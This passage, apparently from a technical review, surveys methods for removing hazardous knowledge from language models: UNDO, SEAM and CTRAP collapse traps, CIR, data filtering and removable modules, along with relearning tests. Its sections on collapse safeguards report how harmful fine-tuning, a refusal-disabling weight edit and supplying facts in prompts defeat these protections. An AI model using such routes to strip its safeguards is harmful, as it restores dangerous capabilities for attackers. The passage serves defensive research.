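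$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage, $\beta$ scales the noise, and $N$ is a set of random numbers of the kind that new models start from. With both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 1, the result is a fresh random model.

Take a weight of 0.05 and a random draw of −0.03, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value in most of the experiments. The two ends of the useful range give

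$$\alpha = 0.2:\quad 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.1 \times (-0.03) = 0.0394,$$

$$\alpha = 0.8:\quad 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times (-0.03) = 0.0076.$$

The first weight keeps nearly 80% of its size, and the second keeps about 15%. In both cases, shrinking the old value causes most of the change, and the noise adds little.

Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, with five random seeds. Each repair ran until the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it had gone once through the original training data. They then ran the relearning test and scored resistance as

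$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $P$ is performance on the unwanted task after relearning. A score of 0 means that UNDO added nothing to ordinary unlearning, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as filtering the data and training from scratch.

More damage increased resistance and made the repair longer. In the language task the relationship was roughly linear, and even $\alpha=0.2$ made a noticeable difference. The arithmetic task needed an $\alpha$ of about 0.55 before the gain was meaningful. At $\alpha=0.6$, the repair used about 35% of the original training data in the language task and 20% in the arithmetic task. The strongest settings matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing.

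A critic in the forum discussion pointed out that getting half of the full resistance still takes about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and called this "brutally expensive". The critic had hoped for nearly full resistance with 1% of that compute, and suspected that noise aimed at the relevant weights could achieve it. Lee and colleagues agreed that targeted noise was promising. They also warned against treating their percentages as fixed, since AI companies may have faster ways to distil.

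The paper's text and tables don't show whether the dose that makes a model collapse is also the dose that removes the knowledge, because they give no score for a model between the damage and the repair. But in the language task, resistance grew gradually over the whole range of doses. If the model collapsed at a low dose, most of the removal required further damage, and if it collapsed only at a high dose, some of the removal happened without a collapse. Either way, collapse would be a poor marker of removal.

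### Is it the damage or the repair that removes the skill?

UNDO first damages the weights, then changes them again through many steps of distillation. Some of the experiments used $\beta=0$, which leaves out the noise and multiplies every weight by the same number. This destroys no information, because anyone who knew that $\alpha$ was 0.25 could divide every weight by 0.75 and recover the unlearned model, including its suppressed knowledge. In those runs, any removal must have happened during distillation.

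Lee and colleagues also varied the noise while holding $\alpha$ fixed, and it made little difference. If the noise and the weights start out at a similar size, then at $\alpha=0.7$ the noise is more than twice as large as what remains of a typical weight when $\beta=1$, and about an eighth as large when $\beta=0.05$. Yet small values of $\beta$ generally worked as well as $\beta=1$ or better, and extra noise clearly helped only when $\alpha$ was as low as 0.1. If removal depended mainly on scrambling the old weights, the amount of noise should have mattered much more.

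A more likely explanation is that the damage creates errors for distillation to correct, since an undamaged student would be identical to its teacher. The damaged student has to rebuild its English from weakened weights, and the changes it makes are large compared with what is left. Matching the teacher's predictions doesn't reward rebuilding Korean, so the old structure for Korean gets overwritten or stays weak. The paper doesn't test this explanation directly.

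On this account, removal needs both enough damage and a repair signal free of the unwanted skill. Output matching had a clean signal but undamaged weights, and the old skill came back quickly. In arithmetic, the RMU students started from random weights, but their teacher probably still leaked the skill, and they did worse than the other students. The collapsed Yi-6B models also had damaged weights, but most repairs used the forget set. How much knowledge a damaged model ends up with therefore depends partly on who repairs it and with what data.

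### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

The Korean and arithmetic models were small, and the unwanted skill made up a large, easily separated share of their training. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights, using the biology and computer-security questions of WMDP. They used MaxEnt or RMU to unlearn the material, shrank every weight by a quarter without adding noise, and distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% as many as the roughly two trillion Google had used to train the original.

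UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration under the most effective of several relearning tests. But it also lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods designed to resist relearning offered a similar balance between lost general performance and resistance. UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it had shown in the small models, where the comparison used $\alpha=0.6$.

Stronger damage was not an option because the repair couldn't restore the model's general performance. The original Gemma model scored 55% on MMLU. After the repair, it scored 49% at $\alpha=0.25$, 37% at 0.35 and 25%, the level of guessing, at 0.6. The small models had recovered from damage at $\alpha=0.6$, but needed a fifth to a third of their original training data to do so. Lee and colleagues expect that a company with the original data and more computing power could repair stronger damage, which is plausible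 but untested at this scale.

One of the relearning tests on Gemma began by shrinking the weights by 5%. Models protected by RepNoise, which pushes the internal activations for unwanted material towards random noise, relearned that material much more easily in this test than in the others. A little damage can therefore make suppressed knowledge easier to recover, presumably because it disturbs the suppression more than the knowledge.

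### Irreversible at what price?

A common objection to claims of removal is that damage is only ever irreversible for a given amount of repair. Someone with the original data and enough computing power can train any weights, even random ones, to full performance. When a repair fails, as it did for four of the collapsed Yi-6B runs, the failure only sets a lower limit on how much repair that method would need.

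The objection is right about the word, but removal can still be measured, because the score that Lee and colleagues use compares the altered model with one never trained on that knowledge, after the same amount of retraining. The comparison also shows when a test is too strong to be informative. Even the model that had never seen multiplication or division reached about 50% of full performance on them during the 500 relearning steps, so high accuracy after such a test is little evidence that knowledge remained unless a never-trained model is tested too.

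Severe collapse creates a different problem, because a relearning test only works if the model can still learn. If training no longer improves anything, a failure to regain the target knowledge doesn't show that this knowledge in particular was removed. The Gemma model at $\alpha=0.6$ comes close to this, since it still scored at chance on MMLU after 300 million tokens of repair. The small models recovered most of their general performance before the relearning test, so they are much better evidence of removal than any model that stayed broken.

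### Collapse as a safeguard

Some researchers now design models to collapse. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can undo its safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. *CTRAP* (2025) argues that selective unlearning can't prevent this for long, because a capable model quickly relearns the patterns in the harmful data. It proposes a trap that makes the model lose all its abilities if someone trains it for harm. During safety training, the developer simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary requests with a fixed error token.

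Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, use a different mechanism, called SEAM. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss $L_b$ on harmless ones. A harmful fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes the harmless loss to about

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_a) \approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\, g_a\cdot g_b .$$

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposing directions. Their dot product $g_a\cdot g_b$ is then negative, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. The training also raises the loss on harmful examples, so an attacker has to train the model for longer and damages it more in the process.

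Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates, 20 times each. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average score for replies to harmful requests, and general performance is the average score on four multiple-choice tests. Both versions of the model scored about 51% on those tests before the attack.

| Learning rate | Ordinary model: harmfulness, general performance (%) | SEAM: harmfulness, general performance (%) |
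|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 47.3, 51.7 | 2.6, 47.9 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5, 50.6 | 3.1, 42.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 80.4, 49.7 | 5.5, 39.3 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 78.8, 49.8 | 0.2, 25.8 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 79.5, 50.2 | 0.0, 26.6 |

They count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while general performance stays above 30%. None of the runs in the table meets that standard, but at least three of their other runs do. For example, a Llama model with three billion weights ended at 17.5% harmfulness and 40.4% general performance. Its harmfulness was still far below the 77.4% that the same model reached without SEAM.

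Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a collapsed model by training it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes. General performance rose from 24.5% to 25.5% with harmless examples, 24.9% with harmful ones and 25.8% with a mixture. They conclude that full repair might take about as many resources as training from scratch. But the model trained on harmful examples stayed at 0.1% harmfulness, although 1,000 such examples had raised the ordinary model to nearly 80%. The collapsed model learned so little from its training data that it may be stuck at a point where this particular repair can't work. They tried only one learning rate, so the result doesn't establish what knowledge the weights still held.

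For a safeguard, the released model matters more than the collapsed one, and the released model seems to have kept the knowledge. Wang and colleagues also tested an edit that disables refusals directly instead of fine-tuning on harmful examples. It succeeded 98–99% of the time on both the ordinary model and the SEAM version. Additional refusal training brought this down to 36%. The success rate measures compliance rather than the accuracy of the answers, but it shows that the trap covers one route to harmful output and leaves at least one other open. A collapse also ruins only the copy under attack, so anyone who downloaded the weights can go back to the original file and try something else.

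Longer fine-tuning alone can defeat some of these defences. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on four open models, training on 9,000 harmful examples for three full passes at three learning rates. Two of the six, CTRAP and SDD, rely on collapse. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one reached 0.528.

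The intended collapse sometimes failed to happen. With CTRAP on Zephyr-7B at the highest learning rate, harmfulness climbed from 0.028 to 0.521, while general performance fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, leaving the attacker with a harmful model that still worked. VAA, a defence that aims to keep refusals stable when the weights change, gave the most lasting protection in the study. On Zephyr, the VAA model's harmfulness never rose above 0.069, though it started with much lower general performance than the undefended model (0.425 against 0.664). Zloczower and colleagues note that the attack ran for only three passes, so they can't say whether VAA would withstand a longer one.

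They didn't test SEAM, which may resist long fine-tuning better. When Wang and colleagues attacked it at much lower learning rates for up to 50,000 steps, the model collapsed in the longest runs and showed no measurable harmfulness. This is good evidence that SEAM withstands slow fine-tuning of this kind, though it comes from SEAM's own designers and a single model.

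## The view that real removal leaves general performance almost untouched

A model that had never read anything about France would still write good English and do arithmetic. If unlearning removed a few facts and nothing else, the model should do about as well as before on everything unrelated to those facts. Sondej and Yang go further. They argue that a little further training will mostly reverse forgetting that damages the rest of the model, even slightly, while forgetting that does no such damage will last. If so, a model whose general performance has collapsed would be among the least likely to have lost the knowledge permanently.

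### Fifty runs and a threshold of 0.1%

Their main evidence is a set of 50 unlearning runs scored on WMDP questions. They split each run into two phases, before and after the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. No user would notice a rise that small. If the loss starts at 2.5, the model gives the correct next token about 0.25% less probability than before.

Every run ended with the same relearning test. Accuracy rose again, but at most to the level it had reached when the run crossed the threshold. If a run lowered accuracy from 60% to 45% in the first phase and to 30% in the second, relearning might bring it back to 45%, but no higher. Relearning reversed most of the forgetting from the second phase but left the forgetting from the first intact. Sondej and Yang think this explains why Deeb and Roger, who had allowed the retain loss to rise by 5%, saw almost no lasting forgetting.

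The held-out facts test uses 80% of the forgotten facts for training and the other 20% for scoring, which makes it a better test than most of the repairs on Yi-6B.

The threshold is less certain than the pattern. Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so they tested it on the same 50 runs they used to choose it. A proper test would fix the threshold in advance and use new runs. The harmless forgetting also came first in every run, so something else about the early steps might explain why it lasted. For example, the facts that are easiest to isolate may be removed first.

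### Why the forgetting reverses

Sondej and Yang blame the overlap between facts. An update meant to remove a fact about Paris is 84% similar to the one for Madrid, so it mostly damages what the model knows about capitals in general. Later training on related text repairs that damage.

One way to limit the spillover is to leave the weights that affect other facts out of the update. Sondej and Yang used the fact about Rome to predict which parts of the Paris update would harm the fact about Madrid, and removed those parts. They then compared the remaining harm to the Madrid fact with the effect on a reworded version of the Paris fact, which the update was meant to affect. Leaving out individual weights worked poorly because the harmful ones differed from fact to fact. Leaving whole rows and columns of the weight matrix out of the update reduced the ratio of harm to intended effect from 33%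 to 5%.

Rows and columns work better because of how training computes an update. For one token, let $a$ be the activation vector that enters a weight matrix, and let $g$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss at the matrix's output. With step size $\eta$, the change in the weights is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^{\top}.$$

When a different sentence later produces the activation $b$ as input to the same matrix, this change shifts the output by $-\eta\, g\,(a\cdot b)$, so the effect on that sentence depends on how much $a$ and $b$ overlap.

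In an invented example, each activation has three numbers. The first stands for "the name of a capital goes here", the second for France and the third for Spain. If a sentence about France gives $a=(3,1,0)$ and one about Spain gives $b=(3,0,1)$, then $a\cdot a=10$ and $a\cdot b=9$, so an update aimed at France shifts the output for Spain 90% as much as the output for France. Removing the shared first number from $a$ before computing the update leaves $(0,1,0)$. The update still affects France, since $(0,1,0)\cdot a=1$, but no longer affects Spain, since $(0,1,0)\cdot b=0$.

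### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

Real activations have no labels like these, so Sondej and Yang's method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), has to find the shared patterns. It assumes that whatever is common across many texts is irrelevant to any one fact. On the first pass through the forget set, CIR leaves the model unchanged and records the activations entering each MLP module and the gradients at its output. It then computes the average and principal components of the recorded activations. The principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most.

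From the second pass on, CIR removes these directions from each activation before using it:

$$a' = a-(a\cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a'-\sum_{i=1}^{24}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i .$$

Here $m$ is the average activation scaled to length one, and $v_1,\dots,v_{24}$ are the leading principal components. The gradients go through the same procedure with 36 components. The weight update becomes

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g_{\text{pure}}\, a_{\text{pure}}^{\top}.$$

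CIR recomputes the components after every pass because they drift as the model changes. It worked about equally well with anywhere from 12 to 48 components.

CIR can use any unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang first tried losses on the model's final output, and the best of these stopped the model from producing the forgotten answer but not from recognising it in a multiple-choice question. They got better results by targeting the outputs of the MLPs in the early-middle layers (6 to 12 of 32):

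$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLP}} = \frac{\max(0,\; o\cdot o_{\text{ref}})}{\bar n^{2}},$$

where $o$ is the MLP's current output, $o_{\text{ref}}$ is its output in the original model and $\bar n$ is the average length of the original outputs. The loss reaches zero when the new output is at right angles to the old one, and then training stops pushing.

An earlier method, Circuit Breakers, has a similar aim, but it targets the running total that all layers add to and measures the angle between the old and new vectors. Training can widen that angle by adding a large random vector while leaving the old pattern in place, which disrupts the model without erasing much. A loss based on the dot product doesn't reward this. Moving the target from the running total to the MLP outputs also improved the balance between forgetting and disruption by 40%.

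### CIR against Circuit Breakers

The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B and 144 biology and 203 computer security questions from WMDP. The forget set contained three short sentences per question. Training with CIR had to stop once the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%. Circuit Breakers and gradient difference were allowed a 3% rise, because at 0.1% neither had lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

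After the relearning test, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times as large as the best baseline's in biology and 30 times as large in computer security. These ratios make the difference look larger than it is, because the baselines' accuracy had almost fully recovered and their remaining reductions, the divisors, were close to zero.

A search for good settings compares the methods more evenly, since all had the same 0.5% limit and none trained on a retain set. With the best layers for each method, accuracy on computer security after relearning was 55.2% for Circuit Breakers, 43.7% for Circuit Breakers with CIR's projection, and 37.4% for CIR with the MLP loss. Most of the drop came from the projection, which removes the shared directions.

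When Sondej and Yang let CIR disrupt the model by up to 1%, lasting forgetting hardly increased, although the model's probability of generating the forgotten answers kept falling. This fits their claim well, because only the permitted damage changed.

Some of the recovered accuracy may also have come from guessing. Relearning raised accuracy on 21 of the 28 computer-security questions examined. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21, compared with 14% of the other seven. Seven questions are too few to be conclusive, but a model that learned to pick the longest option would seem to remember facts it had lost.

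CIR takes only one to two seconds of GPU time per fact. But the experiments covered just a few hundred facts, and unlearning a whole hazardous field would mean removing far more. Sondej and Yang also don't expect the method to work unchanged on tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the patterns behind a tendency may be common in ordinary text, and CIR would then leave them intact.

### Does the rule hold in other experiments?

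Another group, Xiao, Xu and colleagues, has since run CIR on the same questions and on a third set, Years, about the dates of twentieth-century events (*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, 2026). They continued each method until accuracy was near chance, then ran a held-out facts test. The table shows some of their results on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of the lost accuracy that relearning restored.

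| Questions (original accuracy) | Method | Rise in WikiText loss (%) | Accuracy after unlearning, then after relearning (%) | Share restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security (57.6%) | Gradient ascent | 50.3 | 25.1, then 57.0 | 98 |
| | RMU | 20.7 | 28.7, then 54.6 | 90 |
| | RMU with CIR | 0.6 | 28.0, then 50.5 | 76 |
| | MLP loss with CIR | 0.1 | 20.2, then 37.2 | 45 |
| Biology (64.0%) | RMU | 30.0 | 26.7, then 49.8 | 62 |
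| | RMU with CIR | 1.0 | 27.9, then 47.6 | 55 |
| | MLP loss with CIR | 0.1 | 22.1, then 29.7 | 18 |
| Years (68.4%) | RMU | 20.4 | 33.0, then 64.3 | 88 |
| | RMU with CIR | 10.2 | 30.7, then 37.4 | 18 |
| | MLP loss with CIR | 1.0 | 32.7, then 39.4 | 19 |

CIR made forgetting more durable, and this result replicated on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, where relearning after CIR with the MLP loss raised accuracy by 1 to 14 points. Relearning generally undid more of the forgetting produced by the more disruptive methods.

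But there are exceptions in both directions. On Years, RMU with CIR raised the WikiText loss by 10.2% and lowered MMLU from 65.1% to 57.1%, yet relearning restored only 18% of the lost accuracy. On computer security, the same method raised the loss by just 0.6%, and relearning restored 76%. The best method on computer security raised the loss by only 0.1%, but relearning still reversed nearly half of its forgetting. At one saved checkpoint, the loss had risen by only 0.01%, and relearning still raised accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9%.

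These figures are for WikiText, so they don't directly refute Sondej and Yang's rule, which concerns the loss on the retain set. But Sondej and Yang used WikiText to decide when to stop CIR, and a developer who treated a rise below 0.1% as a guarantee would have been wrong about these runs.

### Which directions the unlearning changes

Xiao and colleagues offer another account of why some forgetting lasts. They split the activations into principal components and measured how far unlearning moved each one, and how much of that movement relearning reversed. Gradient ascent mostly moved the few dominant components, which account for most of the variation, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of this. It reversed much less of the change in the minor components. Other unlearning losses gave the same pattern. Using a simplified, linear model of training, they derive

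$$\text{share reversed along component } k \;\approx\; 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a positive constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses only 3%.

One method removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Adding it to CIR lowered accuracy on computer security after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. In control runs that instead removed the same number of components from the middle of the ranking, or the same number of random directions, accuracy after relearning was 36.9% and 37.6%. WikiText loss rose by 0.1% in all three cases, so the forgetting differed in durability even though the measured disruption was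 the same. Disruption looks more like a common side effect of changing the dominant components than the reason forgetting reverses.

They also doubt Sondej and Yang's explanation of why CIR works. They suggest that it works by putting the changes in directions that relearning reverses slowly, whether or not it spares shared knowledge. Slow relearning isn't the same as removal, because by their formula any change with some variance behind it would reverse given enough steps. They argue that real training would still struggle to restore the minor components, because different examples pull those components in different directions, but this argument rests on the same simplified model.

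### Damage without recovery

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* challenges the rule more directly. The "seemingly irreversible" run on Yi-6B used WAGLE, a technique that edits only the most influential weights. The run lowered retain accuracy by 9.6 points, far more disruption than Sondej and Yang would accept, yet most of the forgetting lasted. In a second run, with a higher learning rate and unrelated data for relearning, forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5%, while retain accuracy fell from 65.5% to 51.4% and recovered to 53.5%. The paper reports similar behaviour in Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3-8B.

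These runs are weaker evidence than they look. Relearning restored only about 2 points of retain accuracy in each run, so it did not repair even the visible damage. If Sondej and Yang's explanation is right, the knowledge returns once the shared representations work again, and in these runs that may never have happened. The relearning data also excluded the forget set and similar facts, so the test was much milder than training on most of the forgotten facts and testing the model on the rest. WAGLE may be able to remove knowledge with moderate damage to general performance, but a stronger relearning test could still bring the knowledge back.

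UNDO is a clearer exception in one respect, because it damages a model heavily and still makes the unwanted skill harder to relearn. But it then rebuilds the model's general performance, so in the small models the final result fits the view that removal need not reduce general performance much. The rule fits edits to a working model better than methods that break a model and rebuild it.

### Facts from pretraining may cost more to remove

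Many unlearning benchmarks, including TOFU, test forgetting on facts that the model has just learned by fine-tuning. The facts that worry developers usually come from pretraining, the initial training on a large amount of text, and may be tied to far more of what the model knows. In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) compared the two cases in LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a model that takes images and text. For the fine-tuned case, they fine-tuned it on 100 fictional people and then made it forget 50. For the pretrained case, they made it forget 20 of 45 celebrities it already knew well.

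Gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO all lowered accuracy on the targets, whether these were fictional people or celebrities. General performance, measured by an image-understanding test called MMBench, fell by at most about 10% of its original value when the targets were fictional people and by more than 90% when they were celebrities. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that pretraining had linked the celebrities to many other people and things, which made them harder to single out.

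The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Kawakami and colleagues specify LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the main weights fixed, for the fictional people but not for the celebrities. Which parts are trained can greatly affect general performance. In a separate comparison, gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it trained both the language model and the layer connecting it to the image reader, but to 48.8 when it trained only the language model. Kawakami and colleagues also didn't run a relearning test, so their results show how much general performance drops when knowledge is suppressed, but not whether any knowledge was removed.

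PULSE shows that a benchmark built on freshly taught facts can make unlearning look much safer than it is, but it doesn't show that pretrained facts are impossible to separate from everything else. CIR's targets also came from pretraining, and it suppressed them with hardly any general damage, so part of the damage in PULSE probably comes from the crude methods it tested.

### Models that never learned the material

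If knowledge of one subject is separable from general performance, it should be possible to build a good model that lacks that knowledge. The simplest way is to leave the relevant text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some with unfiltered data.

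Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which was about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. The weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that a small classifier classified as harmless, so it removed only 5%.

The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The filtered models scored at the level of guessing on a version of the test that doesn't list the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on four general tests, apart from the biology-related parts of MMLU, which they scored separately.

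In fine-tuning on the WMDP biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, the filtered models withstood over ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on WikiText quickly undid Circuit Breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, because harmless text can restore a suppressed ability but can't supply facts the model never learned.

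The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The larger drawback is that a developer has to choose the topics before training starts, and adding one later means training again. The amount of fine-tuning was also modest in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. The researchers think suitable data would be harder to get than computing power, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

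The main way a filtered model can still get the missing knowledge is through the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well, so a filtered model with a search tool could still help with a task that requires the missing knowledge. Adding Circuit Breakers largely blocked this, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with such passages.

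### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents also throws away the harmless sentences in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. In one version, the model read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

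Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model with placeholders, this was about one seven-thousandth of the usual amount, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The model scored near chance on two medical exams, but it did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

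They also compared filtering with RMU, which they applied to an ordinary model after training. RMU left that model much worse at predicting medical text than filtering did. But when they fine-tuned both models on medical articles, the RMU model needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model with placeholders to match an ordinary model. The RMU model had therefore kept more of what it needed to recover.

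Token filtering needs a classifier that identifies the words carrying the unwanted knowledge. Rathi and Radford built a fairly small one that takes little compute to run, but its labels contain errors, and filtering is sensitive to them. Any medical text the classifier misses stays in the training data. A stricter threshold catches more of it but also removes more harmless text.

### Removable modules

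Filtering gives a developer one fixed set of abilities per model. A company that wanted to offer virology only to approved laboratories would have to train a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get both from one training run. The work was a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small extra MLP for each restricted subject to every layer. The output of the combined block is

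$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, the other $E_i$ are the subject modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The main MLP is always on.

Training on virology text switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the shared weights only part of the time, in half of the cases in the main experiment. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. Ordinary text trains the shared weights, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the model learns to work with or without it. After training, a developer can delete the virology module or keep it for approved users. With four modules, there are 16 possible combinations to keep or delete.

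GRAM grew out of earlier work on controlling which weights learn from which data, such as selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an earlier result in which dual-use knowledge went into a removable part of a model's weights.

Roland and colleagues express performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on one deleted topic, and a model trained without that topic scored 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because predicting a story mostly requires knowing ordinary English. On the remaining stories, GRAM scored 0.94 and the filtered model scored 0.96, so the modules slightly reduced general performance.

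The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM came close to filtering in what it kept, what it lost and how well it resisted relearning. Fine-tuning reversed most of the forgetting from MaxEnt, the unlearning method in the comparison. GRAM needed one training run instead of the five needed for filtering, and added at most 10% to the active parameters in the MLP layers. Its results also stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest sizes had only one run each.

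GRAM did better than filtering when Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled. The compute ratio on the subjects the model was supposed to lose was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Filtering treats unlabelled virology as ordinary text, so the model learns it. In GRAM, every module is on for unlabelled text, and a module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb much of what the model learns from such text. This could matter a lot in practice, since nobody can label a web-sized dataset perfectly.

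There is less evidence that GRAM resists relearning than that filtering does. The test used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one six-hundredth of the maximum in *Deep Ignorance*, though on smaller models. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with much more data, even from filtered models. They measured only how well the models predict text, and don't know whether later training to follow instructions would spread the knowledge beyond the modules. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models. Turning a module off also gives no protection against someone who has all the weights, so a developer would have to delete the module before publishing the model.

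Both filtering and modules depend on separating the restricted subject from the rest. Anthropic regards this as an open problem, because some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can remove one and leave the other intact. In that case, even a model trained without the dangerous material might either infer most of it from the rest of its training data or lack knowledge that its users need.

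## Does the return of knowledge prove that it was there all along?

When an unlearned model answers correctly again after further training, the knowledge may have survived in its weights, or the training may have retaught it. The score alone doesn't show which happened. How much the recovery proves depends mainly on the data used in that further training.

Recovery after training on the forget set itself is the weakest evidence that the knowledge was there all along, because that set contains the answers. Training on related text gives better evidence, though a model may work out some of the answers from it. Training on other facts of the same kind is better still, provided the tested facts can't be inferred from them. Training on unrelated text gives the strongest evidence, because a model can't learn the tested facts from it.

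But training data that provide stronger evidence when knowledge returns are also less likely to reveal knowledge that survived. With a small amount of training, the forget set restored most of Yi-6B's accuracy, while unrelated text restored none. Other facts of the same kind are a useful compromise because they resemble the lost facts closely enough to undo suppression but don't contain the answers.

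### Facts that reveal nothing about each other

The held-out facts test comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They begin with a definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, but suppose it dated from 1949 instead. If unlearning removes the date completely, the final weights should be no different in that case, apart from the randomness of training. As an equation,

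$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0,$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ stands for the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ for the weights afterwards. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. If the facts are independent, the retraining can't supply the remaining answers, so any accuracy above chance must come from information already in the model's weights.

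Most of the work lies in finding independent facts. Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

- Years asks when major events of the twentieth century happened.
- For MMLU, they sorted the subjects into ten groups with little overlap. Four groups served for training, one for scoring and five as the retain set.
- WMDP has 3,260 questions on biology and computer security, many of which overlap. They removed questions that test a skill through a repeated template, along with near-duplicates, and kept only 785. The filter was so strict that most of the questions it removed weren't really duplicates.
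- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth. One birthday says nothing about another, but the model first has to learn them by fine-tuning.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger wrote the facts as plain sentences for unlearning but as four-choice questions for the later training and scoring, because a model that has lost a fact should fail in any format. In each run, they trained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

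### An example with 100 facts

Take 100 independent facts, each with a four-choice question. A developer makes a model unlearn all 100, then trains it on 80 of them and scores it on the other 20. The results might look like this:

| Model | Correct answers before training on the 80 | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Unlearned | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Never-trained | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

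The never-trained model should get about 5 right both times, because guessing succeeds a quarter of the time and the other 80 facts don't help. The unlearned model also starts at 5 but reaches 16. A guesser would do that well less than once in a million attempts, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights. After allowing for guesses, the share that came back is

$$\frac{16-5}{18-5}\approx 85\%.$$

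A score of 7 would be much harder to interpret. Guessing produces 7 or more correct answers about a fifth of the time, so the developer couldn't tell whether all the facts were gone or two or three had survived. Repeating the test with a different fifth of the facts held out each time would test all 100 and give a more precise answer.

### How much came back

For their main results, Deeb and Roger considered only unlearning that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5% of its original value. They measured recovery as

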